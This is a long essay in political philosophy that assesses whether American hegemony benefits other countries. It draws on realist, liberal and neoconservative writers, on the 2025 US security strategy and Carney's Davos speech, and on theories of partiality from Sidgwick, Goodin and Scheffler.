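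Advocates of restraint have two main answers. Some think that Europe and Asia could keep the peace without American help, because conquest is now so expensive that a government interested only in its own safety would not attempt it. Brooks and colleagues object that governments also want prestige and status, and sometimes compete hard for both even when nobody threatens them. Other advocates of restraint say that peace in Europe and Asia is not an American interest worth paying for.

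That second answer may be a good reason for Americans to bring their troops home, but it doesn't count against the claim that the rest of the world benefits. According to his opponents' account of his work, Mearsheimer expects an American withdrawal to lead to arms races, the spread of nuclear weapons and possibly war between great powers. So he largely agrees that other countries gain from the American presence. He also thinks the United States will have to play a key part in countering China, because China's neighbours aren't strong enough to do so alone.

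A more damaging objection comes from the Cato Institute's *Security Threats in Contemporary World Politics*, a direct reply to Brooks and colleagues. It argues that American alliances are likely to fail where war is most likely and are unnecessary in most other places. The first claim is plausible for a case like Taiwan. The island matters far more to China than to most Americans, so Chinese leaders might doubt an American promise to fight. Historical cases can't settle the dispute, because it is about what would happen after a withdrawal that has never taken place. Brooks and colleagues accept that scholars can't answer with certainty, and they call withdrawal a "massive experiment".

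### What it costs, and who pays

The three authors do not estimate the cost of deep engagement themselves. The cost is the difference between what the United States spends now and what it would spend under another policy, and they say nobody agrees on either number. They report a figure from their opponents Benjamin Friedman and Justin Logan, of the Cato Institute, who calculated that the United States could save about $900 billion over ten years by ending all its alliances, bringing every soldier home and cutting its forces to match. That is about $90 billion a year, a little over half a percent of American output in 2012.

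Few advocates of restraint want to go that far. Most would keep some commitments, or keep enough forces at home to return in an emergency, which Brooks and colleagues argue would save much less. They also expected American military spending to fall from 4.5 percent of output in 2012 to below 3 percent by 2017 with the alliances intact, and it did fall to a little over 3 percent. Expense is therefore a weaker objection than it first appears, and critics have mostly put more weight on other drawbacks.

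The critics say that rich allies free ride, spending too little on defence because the Americans will protect them anyway. Brooks and colleagues answer that protection is not a public good, so allies who spend little are not free riding in the strict sense. They see a bargain in which allies supply fewer soldiers but more foreign aid and peacekeeping, two areas where the United States contributes too little. They add that when allies neglect their own forces, American military dominance lasts longer.

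This is a reasonable answer to an American taxpayer, but it weakens the wider case for hegemony. If protection is a club good, the United States can demand concessions in return for it, and it does. One former official told Brooks and colleagues that the Americans sought changes on labour, the environment and cars after signing a trade agreement with South Korea. The Koreans "took it all", he said, because failure would have looked like a setback to the alliance. Brooks and colleagues present this as a benefit of deep engagement, which it is for the United States. They aim to show that the policy serves "narrow U.S. national interests", and their article is good evidence that the United States has a motive to keep supplying security. It doesn't show that allies gain more than they give up, although South Korea's eagerness to keep the alliance suggests that South Koreans thought they did.

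Critics also fear that a small ally will drag the United States into a war, but the replies to this are fairly strong. Brooks and colleagues say a clear case is nearly impossible to find, and they cite Tongfi Kim's finding that governments write most alliance treaties to guard against this risk. Jesse Johnson and Brett Leeds studied almost two centuries of disputes and found that defensive alliances deter attacks. They found no evidence that these alliances embolden the states they protect.

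Wars that the United States chooses to fight are a stronger objection. The three authors concede that a country with forces all over the world is more likely to use them, but reply that the objection "essentially boils down to one case", Iraq, which accounted for 67 percent of American casualties in all the country's wars since 1990. But a policy should be judged by its rare disasters too, and Americans were not the only people who died in them.

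Walt also complains that foreign lobbyists have "hijacked" American policy. These lobbyists rely on the same openness that Ikenberry counts as a safeguard. Both writers can be right, because an ally with access can argue for a reckless decision as well as against one. This access probably helps countries with money and friends in Congress more than it helps poor ones.

### Washington and Davos, 2025–26

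Both sides of this debate assumed that the American government would want to lead the order. The second Trump administration has rejected much of that role. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) blames the country's foreign-policy elites for having wanted "permanent American domination of the entire world" after the Cold War. It accuses them of letting allies shift the cost of their own defence onto Americans and of tying American policy to international institutions, some of them hostile to the United States. It rejects "the ill-fated concept of global domination" and says the days of "propping up the entire world order like Atlas" are over.

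Some of this resembles the case for restraint, especially the complaint about free riding. The administration expects NATO allies to keep their pledge to spend 5 percent of output on defence, and wants rich partners to take primary responsibility for their own regions. But it has not given up primacy, and still wants the United States to have the strongest economy and armed forces in the world. It wants American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, to "drive the world forward". It also insists that the United States be "preeminent" in the Western Hemisphere. Vanda Felbab-Brown of Brookings calls this essentially neo-imperialist.

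The strategy keeps some of the services that defenders of hegemony praise. The United States is to preserve freedom of navigation in all crucial sea lanes and continue deterring war in Asia. Other benefits are now conditional. The White House offers better commercial terms and shared technology to countries that do more for their own security and match American export controls. It demands "sole-source contracts for our companies", which no competitor may bid for, from the countries that depend most on the United States. In terms of the economic theory, the administration plans to provide fewer services and collect more from other countries.

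Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, addressed the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026 as the leader of a US ally. His speech, *The Old Order is Not Coming Back* (2026), described a "rupture in the world order" and the end of a "pleasant fiction". DW noted that the United States was then threatening Greenland, a territory of its NATO ally Denmark.

Carney said that countries like Canada had known it was "partially false" that the same rules applied to everyone. The strongest states exempted themselves when it suited them, and international law applied more or less strictly depending on who was accused and who the victim was. But he called this fiction useful, and he credited American hegemony with helping to provide open sea lanes, a stable financial system, collective security and support for settling disputes. He argued that middle powers, which have substantial resources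 but cannot match the strongest states alone, could build a new order themselves rather than look for another hegemon.

Skidelsky (2026), in *On Mark Carney and the Fate of Liberal Economies*, finds a different fiction in the speech. In his reading, Canada and Europe had told themselves that the system enforced its own rules, which disguised how much they depended on American leadership. This is the more serious of the two mistakes, because governments can allow for cheating by the strongest state if they know it happens, but they will not prepare for that state to lose interest in leading if they think the system runs by itself.

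Carney's account is useful evidence because he was criticising the United States and had little reason to exaggerate what it had provided. But Canada is a rich neighbour that did well under the old order. A government harmed by one of those exemptions might describe the same decades less favourably.

### Whether the United States was ever bound

Institutions have sometimes held back an American president. Dwight Eisenhower disliked the commitment to defend Europe but could not change it. In his first term, George W. Bush turned away from the United Nations but left the main economic institutions largely alone. In his second, he went back to working through joint bodies. Brooks and colleagues mention both cases to show how durable the policy was. The cases also fit Ikenberry's theory reasonably well, if binding means that breaking the rules has bad consequences for the state that breaks them.

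In the same article, Ikenberry and his co-authors write that the United States "is not strongly constrained by its institutional commitments", and they give this as the reason the benefits of those commitments far outweigh the costs. This is hard to reconcile with *After Victory*, in which the bargain was supposed to reassure weaker states by constraining the strongest one. If the commitments constrain the United States only weakly, they can't protect Canada or Denmark from very much.

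Ikenberry could answer that a weak constraint is enough when restraint is also in the leading state's interest. Most American presidents thought it was for about seventy years. The 2025 strategy argues instead that the institutions drained American strength, so losing them is no deterrent. This shift also counts against the prediction in *Liberal Leviathan*, because America's lead over China has narrowed since 2011 and the American government has responded by demanding more from its allies and trusting joint institutions less.

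So American power was constrained only loosely, and mostly by its leaders' belief that restraint served the country's interests. That belief lasted through several changes of party and did a lot of good for America's allies. But a safeguard against abuse has to restrain even a government that doesn't hold that belief.

The firmest restraint now in place is domestic. In December 2023 Congress passed a law that forbids the president from withdrawing the United States from NATO without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress. The law can keep the country in the treaty, but the treaty still lets each member decide what help to send.

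## The neoconservative case for American global hegemony

Neoconservatives are American writers and officials who want the United States to stay militarily dominant and use its position to spread democracy. They trust the country's political character, rather than treaties, to keep a dominant America decent. William Kristol and Robert Kagan, then editors at the conservative magazine *The Weekly Standard*, gave this view its best-known statement in 1996, under the name "benevolent global hegemony".

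### Krauthammer's unipolar moment

This case built on an argument the columnist Charles Krauthammer had made six years earlier in *The Unipolar Moment* (Krauthammer, 1990). He was writing during the crisis over Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, when many commentators expected Japan, Germany or a united Europe to become America's equals. He thought the crisis had shown that wealth doesn't automatically bring political influence. In his view, only the United States could be decisive in any conflict anywhere, and this might last three or four decades if Americans didn't wreck their own economy.

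He called the international coalition in the Gulf "pseudo-multilateralism". In his account, a great power acts essentially alone and then "recruits a ship here, a brigade there" so that the action looks collective. He wrote that there would not even have been an embargo without the United States leading, bribing and blackmailing.

Krauthammer's main reason for wanting the United States to enforce order was the spread of weapons. He expected small, hostile dictatorships, which he called "Weapon States", to acquire missiles and nuclear, chemical or biological arms. He thought someone had to deny them the technology, disarm those that got it anyway, and build defences against the rest. Only the United States could do this, in his view, and the alternative to unipolarity "is chaos". He quoted Dick Cheney's forecast that fifteen developing countries would be able to build ballistic missiles by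 2000, and that half of them would have nuclear weapons or be close to having them. Nuclear weapons have spread more slowly than that. Only nine states have them today, though North Korea, one of Krauthammer's examples, is among them. It is hard to tell whether American pressure slowed the spread or Cheney overstated the danger.

### What Kristol and Kagan meant

Krauthammer argued that the United States was dominant and that the world would be dangerous without its dominance. In *Toward a Neo-Reaganite Foreign Policy*, Kristol and Kagan (1996) added a claim about American goodness and a programme for Republicans. They were writing in an election year and thought their party had no foreign policy of its own. They defined a hegemon as "a leader with preponderant influence and authority over all others in its domain". They wrote that the United States already was one and should aim to remain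 one for as long as possible.

That definition doesn't require a hegemon to be benevolent. Their evidence for American benevolence is mostly a list of what the United States had done in the previous six months. Its aircraft carriers had helped deter China from attacking Taiwan, 20,000 of its troops were enforcing a peace agreement in the former Yugoslavia, and its diplomats had helped prevent a coup in Paraguay. They add that America's allies were more worried about it withdrawing than about its dominance.

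This is decent evidence that the allies benefited, but it is little evidence about everyone else. Kristol and Kagan also quote, with approval, a Serbian politician who observed that American satellites were better off than other countries. Serbia had just spent years under international sanctions, so his remark would be true even if the United States did nothing for its satellites except refrain from punishing them.

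Their central claim is that America's "moral goals and its fundamental national interests are almost always in harmony". They believe that the principles of the Declaration of Independence are true for everybody, so Americans who spread them are not just imposing their own preferences. They also believe that Americans are safer and richer in a world of elected governments and free markets. If both beliefs are right, a stronger America is good for foreigners as well. Their model is Ronald Reagan, whose administration pressed for change in friendly dictatorships, such as South Korea and the Philippines, as well as in hostile ones, which they say also brought strategic benefits.

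Kristol and Kagan's claim that American principles and interests "almost always" agree leaves room for exceptions. Peace in Europe suits nearly everyone, but supporting a friendly dictator who sells oil or hosts a naval base may serve American interests while violating American principles. Kristol and Kagan don't say which should give way when the two conflict, though the choice matters to the people living under that dictator.

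### Money, citizens and regime change

Kristol and Kagan made three demands, the first of which was a larger defence budget. The United States was spending about $260 billion a year on defence, and they wanted to add $60 billion to $80 billion a year, an increase of 23 to 31 percent. Government auditors and budget analysts had found that existing forces and purchasing plans were underfunded by $50 billion to $100 billion over five years, or $10 billion to $20 billion a year. A missile defence system could add more than $10 billion a year. Kristol and Kagan also counted the extra weapons purchases that the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted, but gave no separate figure for them.

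They wanted such a large margin because they thought countries like China and Iran wouldn't try to compete with the United States if it looked hopeless, and because deterring a war is cheaper than fighting one. They suggested that the United States adopt a rule for its armed forces similar to that of nineteenth-century Britain, which kept a navy as large as the next two combined. In *The Present Danger*, published in The National Interest, they later raised their request to between $60 billion and $100 billion a year and hoped to turn Krauthammer's "unipolar moment" into a unipolar era.

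Maynes (1998), in *Perils of and for Imperial America*, found it unclear how benevolent a hegemony could be if it required a massive arms increase. This objection is too hasty, because weapons that deter a war also benefit the countries where it would have been fought. But a military lead over every other country includes a lead over allies, who would have to trust the United States with it.

Kristol and Kagan's second demand was public involvement. They worried that the armed forces were becoming a kind of foreign legion, doing hard work abroad for civilians who hardly noticed. They thought a return to the draft was probably not feasible, and called for more reserve service and for presidents to explain the mission.

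The third was moral clarity. They argued that the United States should not do business with every government regardless of how it rules. In some countries, including Iran, Cuba and China, it should pursue policies that would ultimately bring about regime change. They rejected the advice of John Quincy Adams, who said in the 1820s that America should not go "abroad in search of monsters to destroy". They wrote that for a country as strong as the United States had become, leading only by example was "a policy of cowardice and dishonor".

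This third demand goes well beyond rules for relations among states, since it concerns who governs inside them. In *The Present Danger* Kristol and Kagan deny that they want a crusade against every dictatorship. But they decline to give criteria for intervening, saying that judging the national interest is "an art, not a science". Foreign governments therefore cannot work out in advance what would make them a target.

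### Character in place of commitments

Neoconservatives base other states' trust in the United States on its form of government and its aims for the world, whereas Ikenberry bases it on the rules and joint bodies the country has accepted. Both sides point to American democracy, but Ikenberry values it for the access it gives foreign governments. In *The Benevolent Empire*, Kagan (1998) adopts the historian John Lewis Gaddis's idea that "habits of democracy" made Americans compromise with their allies as a matter of course. Foreign governments can use the access Ikenberry describes even when Americans are unwilling to compromise, but Kagan's account gives them no equivalent.

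Neoconservatives value alliances but reject giving allies a veto. Kristol and Kagan call the notion that America could act alone "morally bankrupt". But Kagan also argues that countries too weak to solve a problem rarely demand that anybody solve it, so decisions by committee end in inaction. In the hardest cases, he wants the strongest power to decide first, with or without the others, and then ask who will join.

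Kagan and Ikenberry debated the international order in Washington in March 2012 (Brookings Institution, *The Future of the International Order*, 2012). Ikenberry said that power matters, but so do legitimacy and whether an order solves problems states care about. Kagan later called it laughable to claim that the United States had consistently followed rules since 1945. He said other countries look to the United States because it can protect them when they are in danger. Ikenberry himself had accused the George W. Bush administration, in *Liberal Leviathan*, of offering a system in which "America rules the world but does not abide by the rules" (quoted in Council on Foreign Relations, *Summer Reading*).

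Kagan is largely right about the record, but this creates a problem for his argument. If rules have never held the United States back much, other countries' safety depends almost entirely on its character. Charles Kupchan, the third speaker, doubted that we can predict a country's foreign policy well from its form of government. He said that India is a democracy but votes with the United States at the United Nations about 20 percent of the time. He was talking about rising powers, but if we can't use democracy to predict how India will behave, we can't use it to predict much about how a dominant America will.

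### McDougall and the limits of good intentions

Some of the sharpest criticism came from the right. The historian Walter McDougall, in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why Some Neo-Cons Are Wrong About U.S. Foreign Policy*, called benevolent hegemony "a contradiction in terms". A dominant state can leave others better off, so the phrase isn't literally contradictory. His argument is a prediction that a self-righteous bid for hegemony will make rivals hostile and allies nervous. Rivals had already begun to turn hostile. In April 1996 the leaders of Russia and China jointly denounced "hegemonism", which Kristol and Kagan advised Americans to take as a compliment.

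McDougall accepted that the United States should lead and affirm its values. But he thought it had done best when it opposed would-be hegemons such as Germany and the Soviet Union, because it was then defending other countries' right to be different. He also distinguished between promoting democracy to weaken an aggressive dictatorship and making an enemy of a dictatorship because it is slow to adopt American values. He argued that Reagan did the former and was cautious about using force, sending troops abroad fewer times in eight years than Clinton did in four. McDougall warned that a country that goes looking for monsters will find them, "even if you have to create them".

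Kristol and Kagan also claimed that leaders can persuade Americans to take up global responsibilities, and cited the military build-ups of the early 1950s and the 1980s. McDougall objected that the public had rallied only after a shock, first the Korean War and later the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. If he is right, a hegemony that depends on public enthusiasm may need recurring foreign threats to sustain it.

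Even if Americans sincerely mean well, their sincerity doesn't restrain them, because a government that is sure of its motives has less reason to listen when others object. Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist once close to the neoconservatives, told The American Prospect that he had accepted the line that "we're benevolent hegemons" until he toured Europe with a book and heard what people there thought. He later added that the doctrine assumed a hegemon "not only well intentioned but competent as well" (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2006), and he thought the Iraq war had proved the critics right about competence.

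Kagan himself supplied some of the best evidence for this objection. He described American policy in the Cold War as enlightened self-interest that came close to generosity. The United States rebuilt its economic competitors and risked nuclear attack on its own cities to protect its allies. But he also wrote that the Soviet Union had "disciplined Americans" into seeing that a generous policy served them, and that by 1998 this discipline was "no longer present". If American generosity depended partly on a rival, national character doesn't fully explain it, and we should least expect it to last in a world without rivals.

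### Compared with whom?

The strongest neoconservative answer compares the United States with other powers, so it doesn't require Americans to be especially good. When considering America's faults in 1998, Kagan asked, "compared with whom?" He doubted that France, China, Germany, Japan or Russia would use the same power more wisely, and thought Britain had used its own power worse. He concluded that if there is to be one superpower, the world is better off with the United States in that role. Some Americans now make the same argument about AI, saying that if one country is to dominate it, the United States would be better than China.

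This is persuasive as a ranking of possible hegemons, at least for 1998. But it assumes there will be one superpower, so it can't rule out shared power. Suppose other countries gain 50 a year under American dominance and would gain 20 under Chinese dominance, while shared power would bring them 60 if it worked and 10 if it collapsed into war. Shared power is then a better bet than American dominance if it has more than an 80 percent chance of working, and the figure for Chinese dominance doesn't affect that comparison.

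The answer sets a low standard for the hegemon. On the same numbers, if Chinese dominance is the only alternative, the United States could take another 30 a year from other countries before they would be worse off than under China. If the rival were worse, the hegemon could take even more and still call itself benevolent.

Kagan therefore needs a separate argument that shared power fails. In 1998 he pointed to the eighteenth century, when he said the first "Concert of Europe" operated and great powers fought constantly. But historians usually date the Concert from 1815, and its members then avoided war with one another for almost forty years. Krauthammer would credit Britain for that peace, and the Concert's more conservative members used it to crush liberal revolutions. Still, it shows that several great powers can share a continent without constant war.

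In *The World America Made* (2012), Kagan put more weight on what happened when the European order collapsed. He told the Brookings audience that the number of democracies rose from five at the end of the nineteenth century to about 25 after the First World War, then fell to ten by the eve of the Second. Today there are more than 100, and the great powers have not fought one another since 1945. He attributes both mainly to American power and expects both to fade if that power does. The interwar collapse is a serious warning, but those years lacked strong international institutions as well as a willing leader. Kagan replies in the book that every attempt to make an international body responsible for keeping the peace has failed. Keohane objects that nobody has really tried, because each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council has always had a veto.

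Kagan also argues that other countries don't want shared power, since they won't pay for it. He wrote in 1998 that if Europeans wanted it, they would be raising their defence budgets instead of cutting them. The Cato Institute's *The World America Made*, a critical review of Kagan's 2012 book, counters that American guarantees are a large part of why allies spend so little. Kagan partly agrees, saying that Germany and Japan would have chosen differently after the Second World War without American influence. Low spending by protected allies is therefore weak evidence of what they would do unprotected. The review adds that Kagan admits he can't prove that American power was the decisive cause of the long peace.

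Kagan also assumes that power lost by the United States would go to autocracies. Foreign Policy Blogs' *Of Power and Bunk* (2012) questions this, since Europe was collectively the world's largest economic power and hardly autocratic. Krauthammer's point about the Gulf crisis is a fair reply, because Europe's wealth had not enabled it to act as one. But that is a reason to help Europe act together, which Kagan's preference for American primacy discourages.

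Finally, the comparison treats each country's character as fixed. In 1998, Kagan compared the America he knew with a hypothetical French or Chinese superpower. Two decades later, in *The world America made—and Trump wants to unmake*, he listed the American president alongside Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping among those damaging the liberal order. The United States had the same constitution and was still the strongest military power, but its voters had chosen a leader with different purposes, as they can at any election.

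## Whether favouring one's own country can be justified by benefits to the world

Each defence of hegemony described so far lets the dominant state put its own citizens first, even though its choices affect everyone. This partiality needs a moral justification, and the usual one is that everyone is better off if each government looks after its own people.

Some people think that governments need not justify favouring their own country by its benefits to the world. In *In the national interest* (2005), the philosopher Allen Buchanan examines the doctrine that the national interest alone should always determine foreign policy, which he says many leaders and diplomats endorse. Hans Morgenthau, a leading twentieth-century realist, called the national interest "the one guiding star". Buchanan also attacks a weaker doctrine, that a government may consider only the national interest if it chooses.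 Parsons (2007), in *Review of “In the national interest” by Allen Buchanan*, points out that this would allow a strong country to invade a harmless neighbour for gain.

One defence of the weaker doctrine resembles the economic case for free markets. According to this argument, rational, self-interested and equal states will produce the same results by pursuing their own advantage as by obeying a common morality. Buchanan thinks its defenders have yet to show this. Even if they did, the argument would not apply to a hegemon, because a hegemon and its neighbours are not equals.

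### Impartial reasons for partial rules

The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick gave a more careful defence in *The Elements of Politics*. He held states to the same standard as individuals, the happiness of everyone their actions affect, and called the opposite view "essentially immoral". But he thought people usually do more for the general happiness by concentrating on a limited part of it. He wrote that a state's interest must give way in the exceptional cases where it conflicts with the interest of the whole.

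Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, gives several reasons for concentrating our help on the people closest to us. We know more about their needs, and most of us can't do much good for more than a few people. Affection makes us more willing to help and our help more welcome. People also come to expect this help and suffer if it doesn't arrive. He adds that none of these reasons is "absolute and conclusive".

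Only some of this applies to governments. Danish officials know more about schools in Denmark than in Peru, and they have the staff and legal powers to run the Danish ones. The point about affection applies less well, since most Danes have never met each other. Sidgwick still thought that patriotic feeling was indispensable to social wellbeing in his time. That was one reason he thought states were entitled to restrict immigration, though he suspected that a world of open borders was "the ideal of the future".

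Philosophers now call this way of thinking two-level consequentialism, and its best-known defender is R. M. Hare. Consequentialists judge actions by their results. On Hare's view, people should mostly follow simple rules, such as looking after their own children, without working out the results each time. At other times, they should ask which rules have the best results when everyone counts equally. The rule that parents look after their own children can pass this test, even though it tells each parent to favour some children over others.

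### Goodin's assigned responsibility

Robert Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, applied this reasoning to nations. He began by observing that international law makes governments treat foreigners better than citizens in some respects. A government may conscript its citizens, tax them while they live abroad, and let factories pollute their air. It may not do these things to foreigners in other countries. American law at the time capped the liability of nuclear plant operators at $560 million, but if an accident in Detroit had contaminated Canada, the cap would not have limited the damages owed to Canadians. So citizenship can't strengthen all of a government's duties, since its duty not to harm people is often weaker toward citizens.

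One explanation is that a country is a mutual-benefit society, whose members accept burdens in return for benefits. Outsiders get no benefits, so they should bear no burdens. Goodin objects that countries don't choose their members this way. Guest workers may contribute for years without getting the full benefits of citizenship, while some severely disabled citizens will never contribute as much as they receive, and most of us think they should remain citizens. His point about guest workers also applies to a hegemon that makes other states pay for its order but puts its own citizens' interests first, because foreigners then contribute without getting the full benefits of membership.

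Goodin himself explains duties to compatriots as "distributed general duties". Everyone has duties to everyone else, but people often carry them out better if they divide up the work. Suppose hundreds of people on a beach see a swimmer drowning. If they all rush in, they will get in each other's way and some of them may drown too, so the lifeguard should go. Her special duty comes entirely from her appointment, not from any special tie to the swimmer. Hospital patients likewise do better when each has their own doctor than when every doctor divides her time equally among all the patients.

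In this model, national borders work like the lists that assign patients to doctors. The American government owes Americans special care because they are on its list, and it can leave Canadians to the Canadian government. But a doctor can turn away someone else's patient only if that patient does have another doctor. Similarly, if everyone has a state to plead for them, "then, and only then," Goodin writes, does it work best for each state to plead for its own people. If a clerical error leaves a patient without a doctor, all the doctors are responsible for her, and Goodin argues that all states are responsible for refugees in the same way. He also argues that it is wrong for a state to press its citizens' claims strongly to the disadvantage of people who have no advocate.

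Protectors also need adequate means. If some states have many people to protect and few resources, Goodin thinks the world should reassign responsibilities or send help. He concludes that, in the world as it is, giving priority to compatriots is often, perhaps usually, wrong. Murakami (2025), a study of Goodin's theory of responsibility, connects the assignment of duties with people's vulnerability. This connection helps explain how Goodin's model can justify partiality in principle while implying that much of what governments do is wrong, since the people who most need protection often have the weakest protectors.

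### Three conditions, and what a hegemon does to them

If partiality is only a way of dividing up general duties, it is justified under three conditions:

1. Everyone has a protector who is able to do the job.
2. No protector can override the others.
3. Dividing the work this way does better than the available alternatives.

Goodin states the first condition outright, and the other two follow from his reasoning. He compares states to lawyers who each argue for one client. This one-sidedness works in court because a judge stops either lawyer from silencing the other. If one lawyer could fine her opponent and rewrite the rules of evidence, her devotion to her client would produce worse verdicts. The third condition holds because the division of labour is only a means of protecting people, so this justification for it fails if another arrangement would protect them better.

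A hegemon comes close to breaking the second condition by definition, because it is strong enough to set the main rules. Sidgwick saw a similar problem with war. He was willing to treat it as a way of enforcing international duties, but not between states "decidedly unequal in strength", unless the stronger state had reason to fear that other states would intervene against an obvious injustice.

Great inequality also undermines the first condition, because a weak country's government can't protect its people from the hegemon. Denmark, for example, can protect Greenlanders from most dangers, but not from the United States.

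Defenders of hegemony have a good reply, which is that a hegemon can also act as a backup when other governments can't do their job, as the United States did when Kuwait's government could not protect its people from Iraq. Goodin's model requires such a backup. But a hegemon in that role has less freedom to favour its own citizens. Similarly, a doctor who takes over an absent colleague's ward can't ignore a patient there who is having a heart attack while she treats a sprained ankle on her own list.

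Critics challenged Goodin with the case of a poor country that volunteers to become a colony of a rich one. He replied that his model would allow this only if the country's people had no strong interest in governing themselves and the colonial power promoted their interests instead of exploiting them. He thinks the example seems absurd because we doubt that both are true. The same two conditions apply, in a milder form, to a country living under a hegemon. Republican political theorists would add that even a well-treated country remains exposed to the hegemon's will.

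### The choice of baseline

Whether hegemony meets the third condition depends on what we compare it with. Suppose there are ten states with equal populations. A policy run by the leading state would bring that state a benefit of 10 and each of the others 2. A feasible shared policy would bring every state 4.

| The leading state's policy compared with | Leading state | Each of the other nine | All ten together |
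|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | +10 | +2 | +28 |
| The shared policy | +6 | −2 | −12 |

The leading state can truthfully say that everybody gains from its policy, even though the policy leaves the other nine with only half of what they could have had, as they can truthfully reply. They agree about the policy's effects but disagree about the baseline for judging them. Goodin notes the same problem in a legal case. Whether a fair hearing benefits a foreigner or only avoids harming him depends on how well off he would have been without our intervention.

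Which policy brings the larger total depends on the number of states. With three other states, both policies would bring 16, and with fewer than three the leading state's policy would bring more. But Americans are only about 4 percent of the world's people, so if the figures were gains per person, the average would be 2.3 under the leading state's policy and 4 under the shared one.

A defender of hegemony will probably reply that the shared policy might fail. Suppose that failure would benefit no one. The nine other states should still prefer the shared policy if its chance of success is above 50 percent. But the total expected benefit to all ten states is higher under the shared policy only if that chance is above 70 percent, because the leading state has so much to lose. At 60 percent, a strict utilitarian would therefore side with the leading state against the nine others.

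The leading state does worse under the shared policy even if the policy is certain to succeed, so it has a motive to refuse. If its refusal is the only thing that makes the policy infeasible, it can't defend its dominance by saying that nothing better was available. That defence is reasonable if the obstacle is something else, such as a rival that would cheat.

The other nine states could also pay the leading state to agree to the shared policy. If each gave it 1 from its proceeds, the leading state would end up with 13 and the others with 3 each. Every state would do better than under the leading state's own policy, so even a leading state that cared only about its own citizens should accept, if it trusted the others to keep paying. Putting one's own country first is therefore not always a reason to dominate.

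### Good, better, and entitled

Advocates of hegemony often treat three claims as one: that a state's dominance does good, that it does more good than the alternatives, and that the state may therefore favour its own people. In the example, the first claim is true but the second is false.

The claim about the leading state favouring its own people would need further support even if the shared policy were impossible. Suppose the state adds a trade rule that brings it 3 and costs each of the nine others 1. The others still gain 1 each compared with doing nothing, and the world gains 22, but it would have gained 28 without the rule. The benefits of the state's dominance don't justify the rule, because the state could have supplied them all without it.

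The leading state might say that it will lead only if it gets the extra 3. This can be a fair argument. Sidgwick thought that most people work hardest when they have something to gain, and American voters might refuse to pay for patrols and alliances if they got nothing extra. But then the state may take only as much as it needs to keep its voters willing. To justify the sole-source contracts the White House demanded in 2025, for instance, the United States would have to show that Americans would otherwise stop supplying the services that other countries value.

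Sidgwick's own writing shows how easily the three claims can be confused. In another passage of *The Elements of Politics*, he disapproved of conquest between equally "civilised" peoples, because the conquered would gain too little to make up for alien rule. But he thought order, industry and "a truer science" would compensate peoples he considered "markedly inferior in civilisation" for the likely sacrifice of their interests to those of their conquerors, if the war was justified and the new government was not oppressive by design. He did not ask there whether trade or teaching could have brought the same benefits without foreign rule. David Miller, in *The Political Philosophy of Henry Sidgwick*, criticises the weight Sidgwick gave to common sentiments when applying the principle of utility, citing colonialism as an example. Although Sidgwick's principle counted everyone equally, he relied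 on opinions common among the conquerors to estimate the benefits.

### When the results stop

If benefits to the world justify a hegemon in favouring its own people, it loses that justification when it stops providing those benefits or when a better arrangement becomes available, however much good it did before.

Two-level consequentialists can soften this, since they don't think people should reconsider a rule every time it has a bad result. Goodin thinks bystanders should let the lifeguard work unless she is clearly and grossly incompetent, and that someone should review her appointment separately. America's allies could reason the same way. They would be rash to abandon an alliance over one broken promise, because a replacement would take years to build and they might be in danger in the meantime.

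The comparison with a lifeguard fails when it comes to reviewing performance. A lifeguard has an employer who can dismiss her, but nobody appointed the United States or can dismiss it. The hegemon also usually judges its own results. A state can therefore stay dominant long after its dominance has stopped being justified.

### Duties that need no benefit to the world

Many people would say that this approach misses why we favour our own. Goodin retells the eighteenth-century philosopher William Godwin's story in which you can save only one person from a burning house, either a great public benefactor or your mother. Godwin would save the benefactor, but few readers have agreed with him. Most people think you owe your mother something because she is your mother, whether or not the world benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Justice* describes a similar view of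 nations, in which we need not be embarrassed about favouring our own, because human ties begin with doing so.

Samuel Scheffler (1995), in *Families, Nations, and Strangers*, calls duties of this kind "associative duties". They come from belonging to a group or being in a relationship, and people often have them without choosing to. If citizens of the same country have such duties to each other, their government may put its citizens first whether or not the world benefits.

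It is hard to say which groups create these duties. Sidgwick thought everyone would accept special duties to relatives, friends and fellow countrymen, and "perhaps" to people of one's own race. Almost no philosopher would now defend the last of these duties, although many Victorians sincerely felt it. A strong feeling of loyalty is therefore not enough to show that a duty exists.

Scheffler describes another objection, on behalf of outsiders. Suppose A and B join a group and so owe each other priority, while C belongs to no group. C owes them as much as before, but they now put each other ahead of C. If A and B were already richer, their new duties widen the gap. It doesn't help much if C starts a group with other poor people, because the same degree of favouritism brings more to a richer group. If everyone gives a tenth of their income to their own group, people who earn 100 have 10 each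 to share, and people who earn 10 have 1.

Scheffler neither defends nor rejects associative duties. He thinks they and the principle of equality both have real authority over us, and that this is why the conflict between them is so hard to settle. But even if we firmly believe in associative duties, they don't justify hegemony. A duty to help one's compatriots doesn't obviously include a right to harm foreigners for their sake. Scheffler notes that it is controversial whether we may do things to a stranger for the sake of a brother or a child that we may not do for anyone else. The international law that Goodin describes is stricter about harming foreigners than about failing to help them.

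An American official who appeals to associative duties to fellow citizens may be right to favour Americans, but is no longer arguing that American dominance is good for everyone else. Chinese officials can give the same reason for favouring the Chinese, so it gives a Brazilian no reason to prefer either country as hegemon.

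## The objection that dominant states serve themselves first, tested on the dollar

Leaders of strong countries usually claim that what suits their country suits the world. E. H. Carr, a British historian and former diplomat, thought that most of them sincerely believe it. In *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939), he attacked the idea that states' interests naturally agree. According to The National Interest's *E.H. Carr*, one belief he rejected was that all states have a common interest in peace. After the First World War, Britain and France wanted peace so that they could keep what they had. Germany could want peace too, but it wanted the settlement changed. When British leaders appealed to everyone's interest in peace, they were in effect asking Germany to accept a settlement that favoured Britain. Carr made a similar point about free trade. It suited nineteenth-century Britain, whose factories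 could undersell most others, better than it suited countries trying to start their own industries.

According to *Edward Hallett Carr*, a study of his thought, Carr later wrote that the League of Nations had become "a tool of the satisfied Powers", by which he meant mainly Britain and France. His argument is a good reason to distrust a hegemon's description of its own order, but it doesn't show that the order harms anyone. Carr thought that every international order depends on somebody's power, and that the states that benefit most from an order can keep it only by conceding enough to make it tolerable to those that benefit least.

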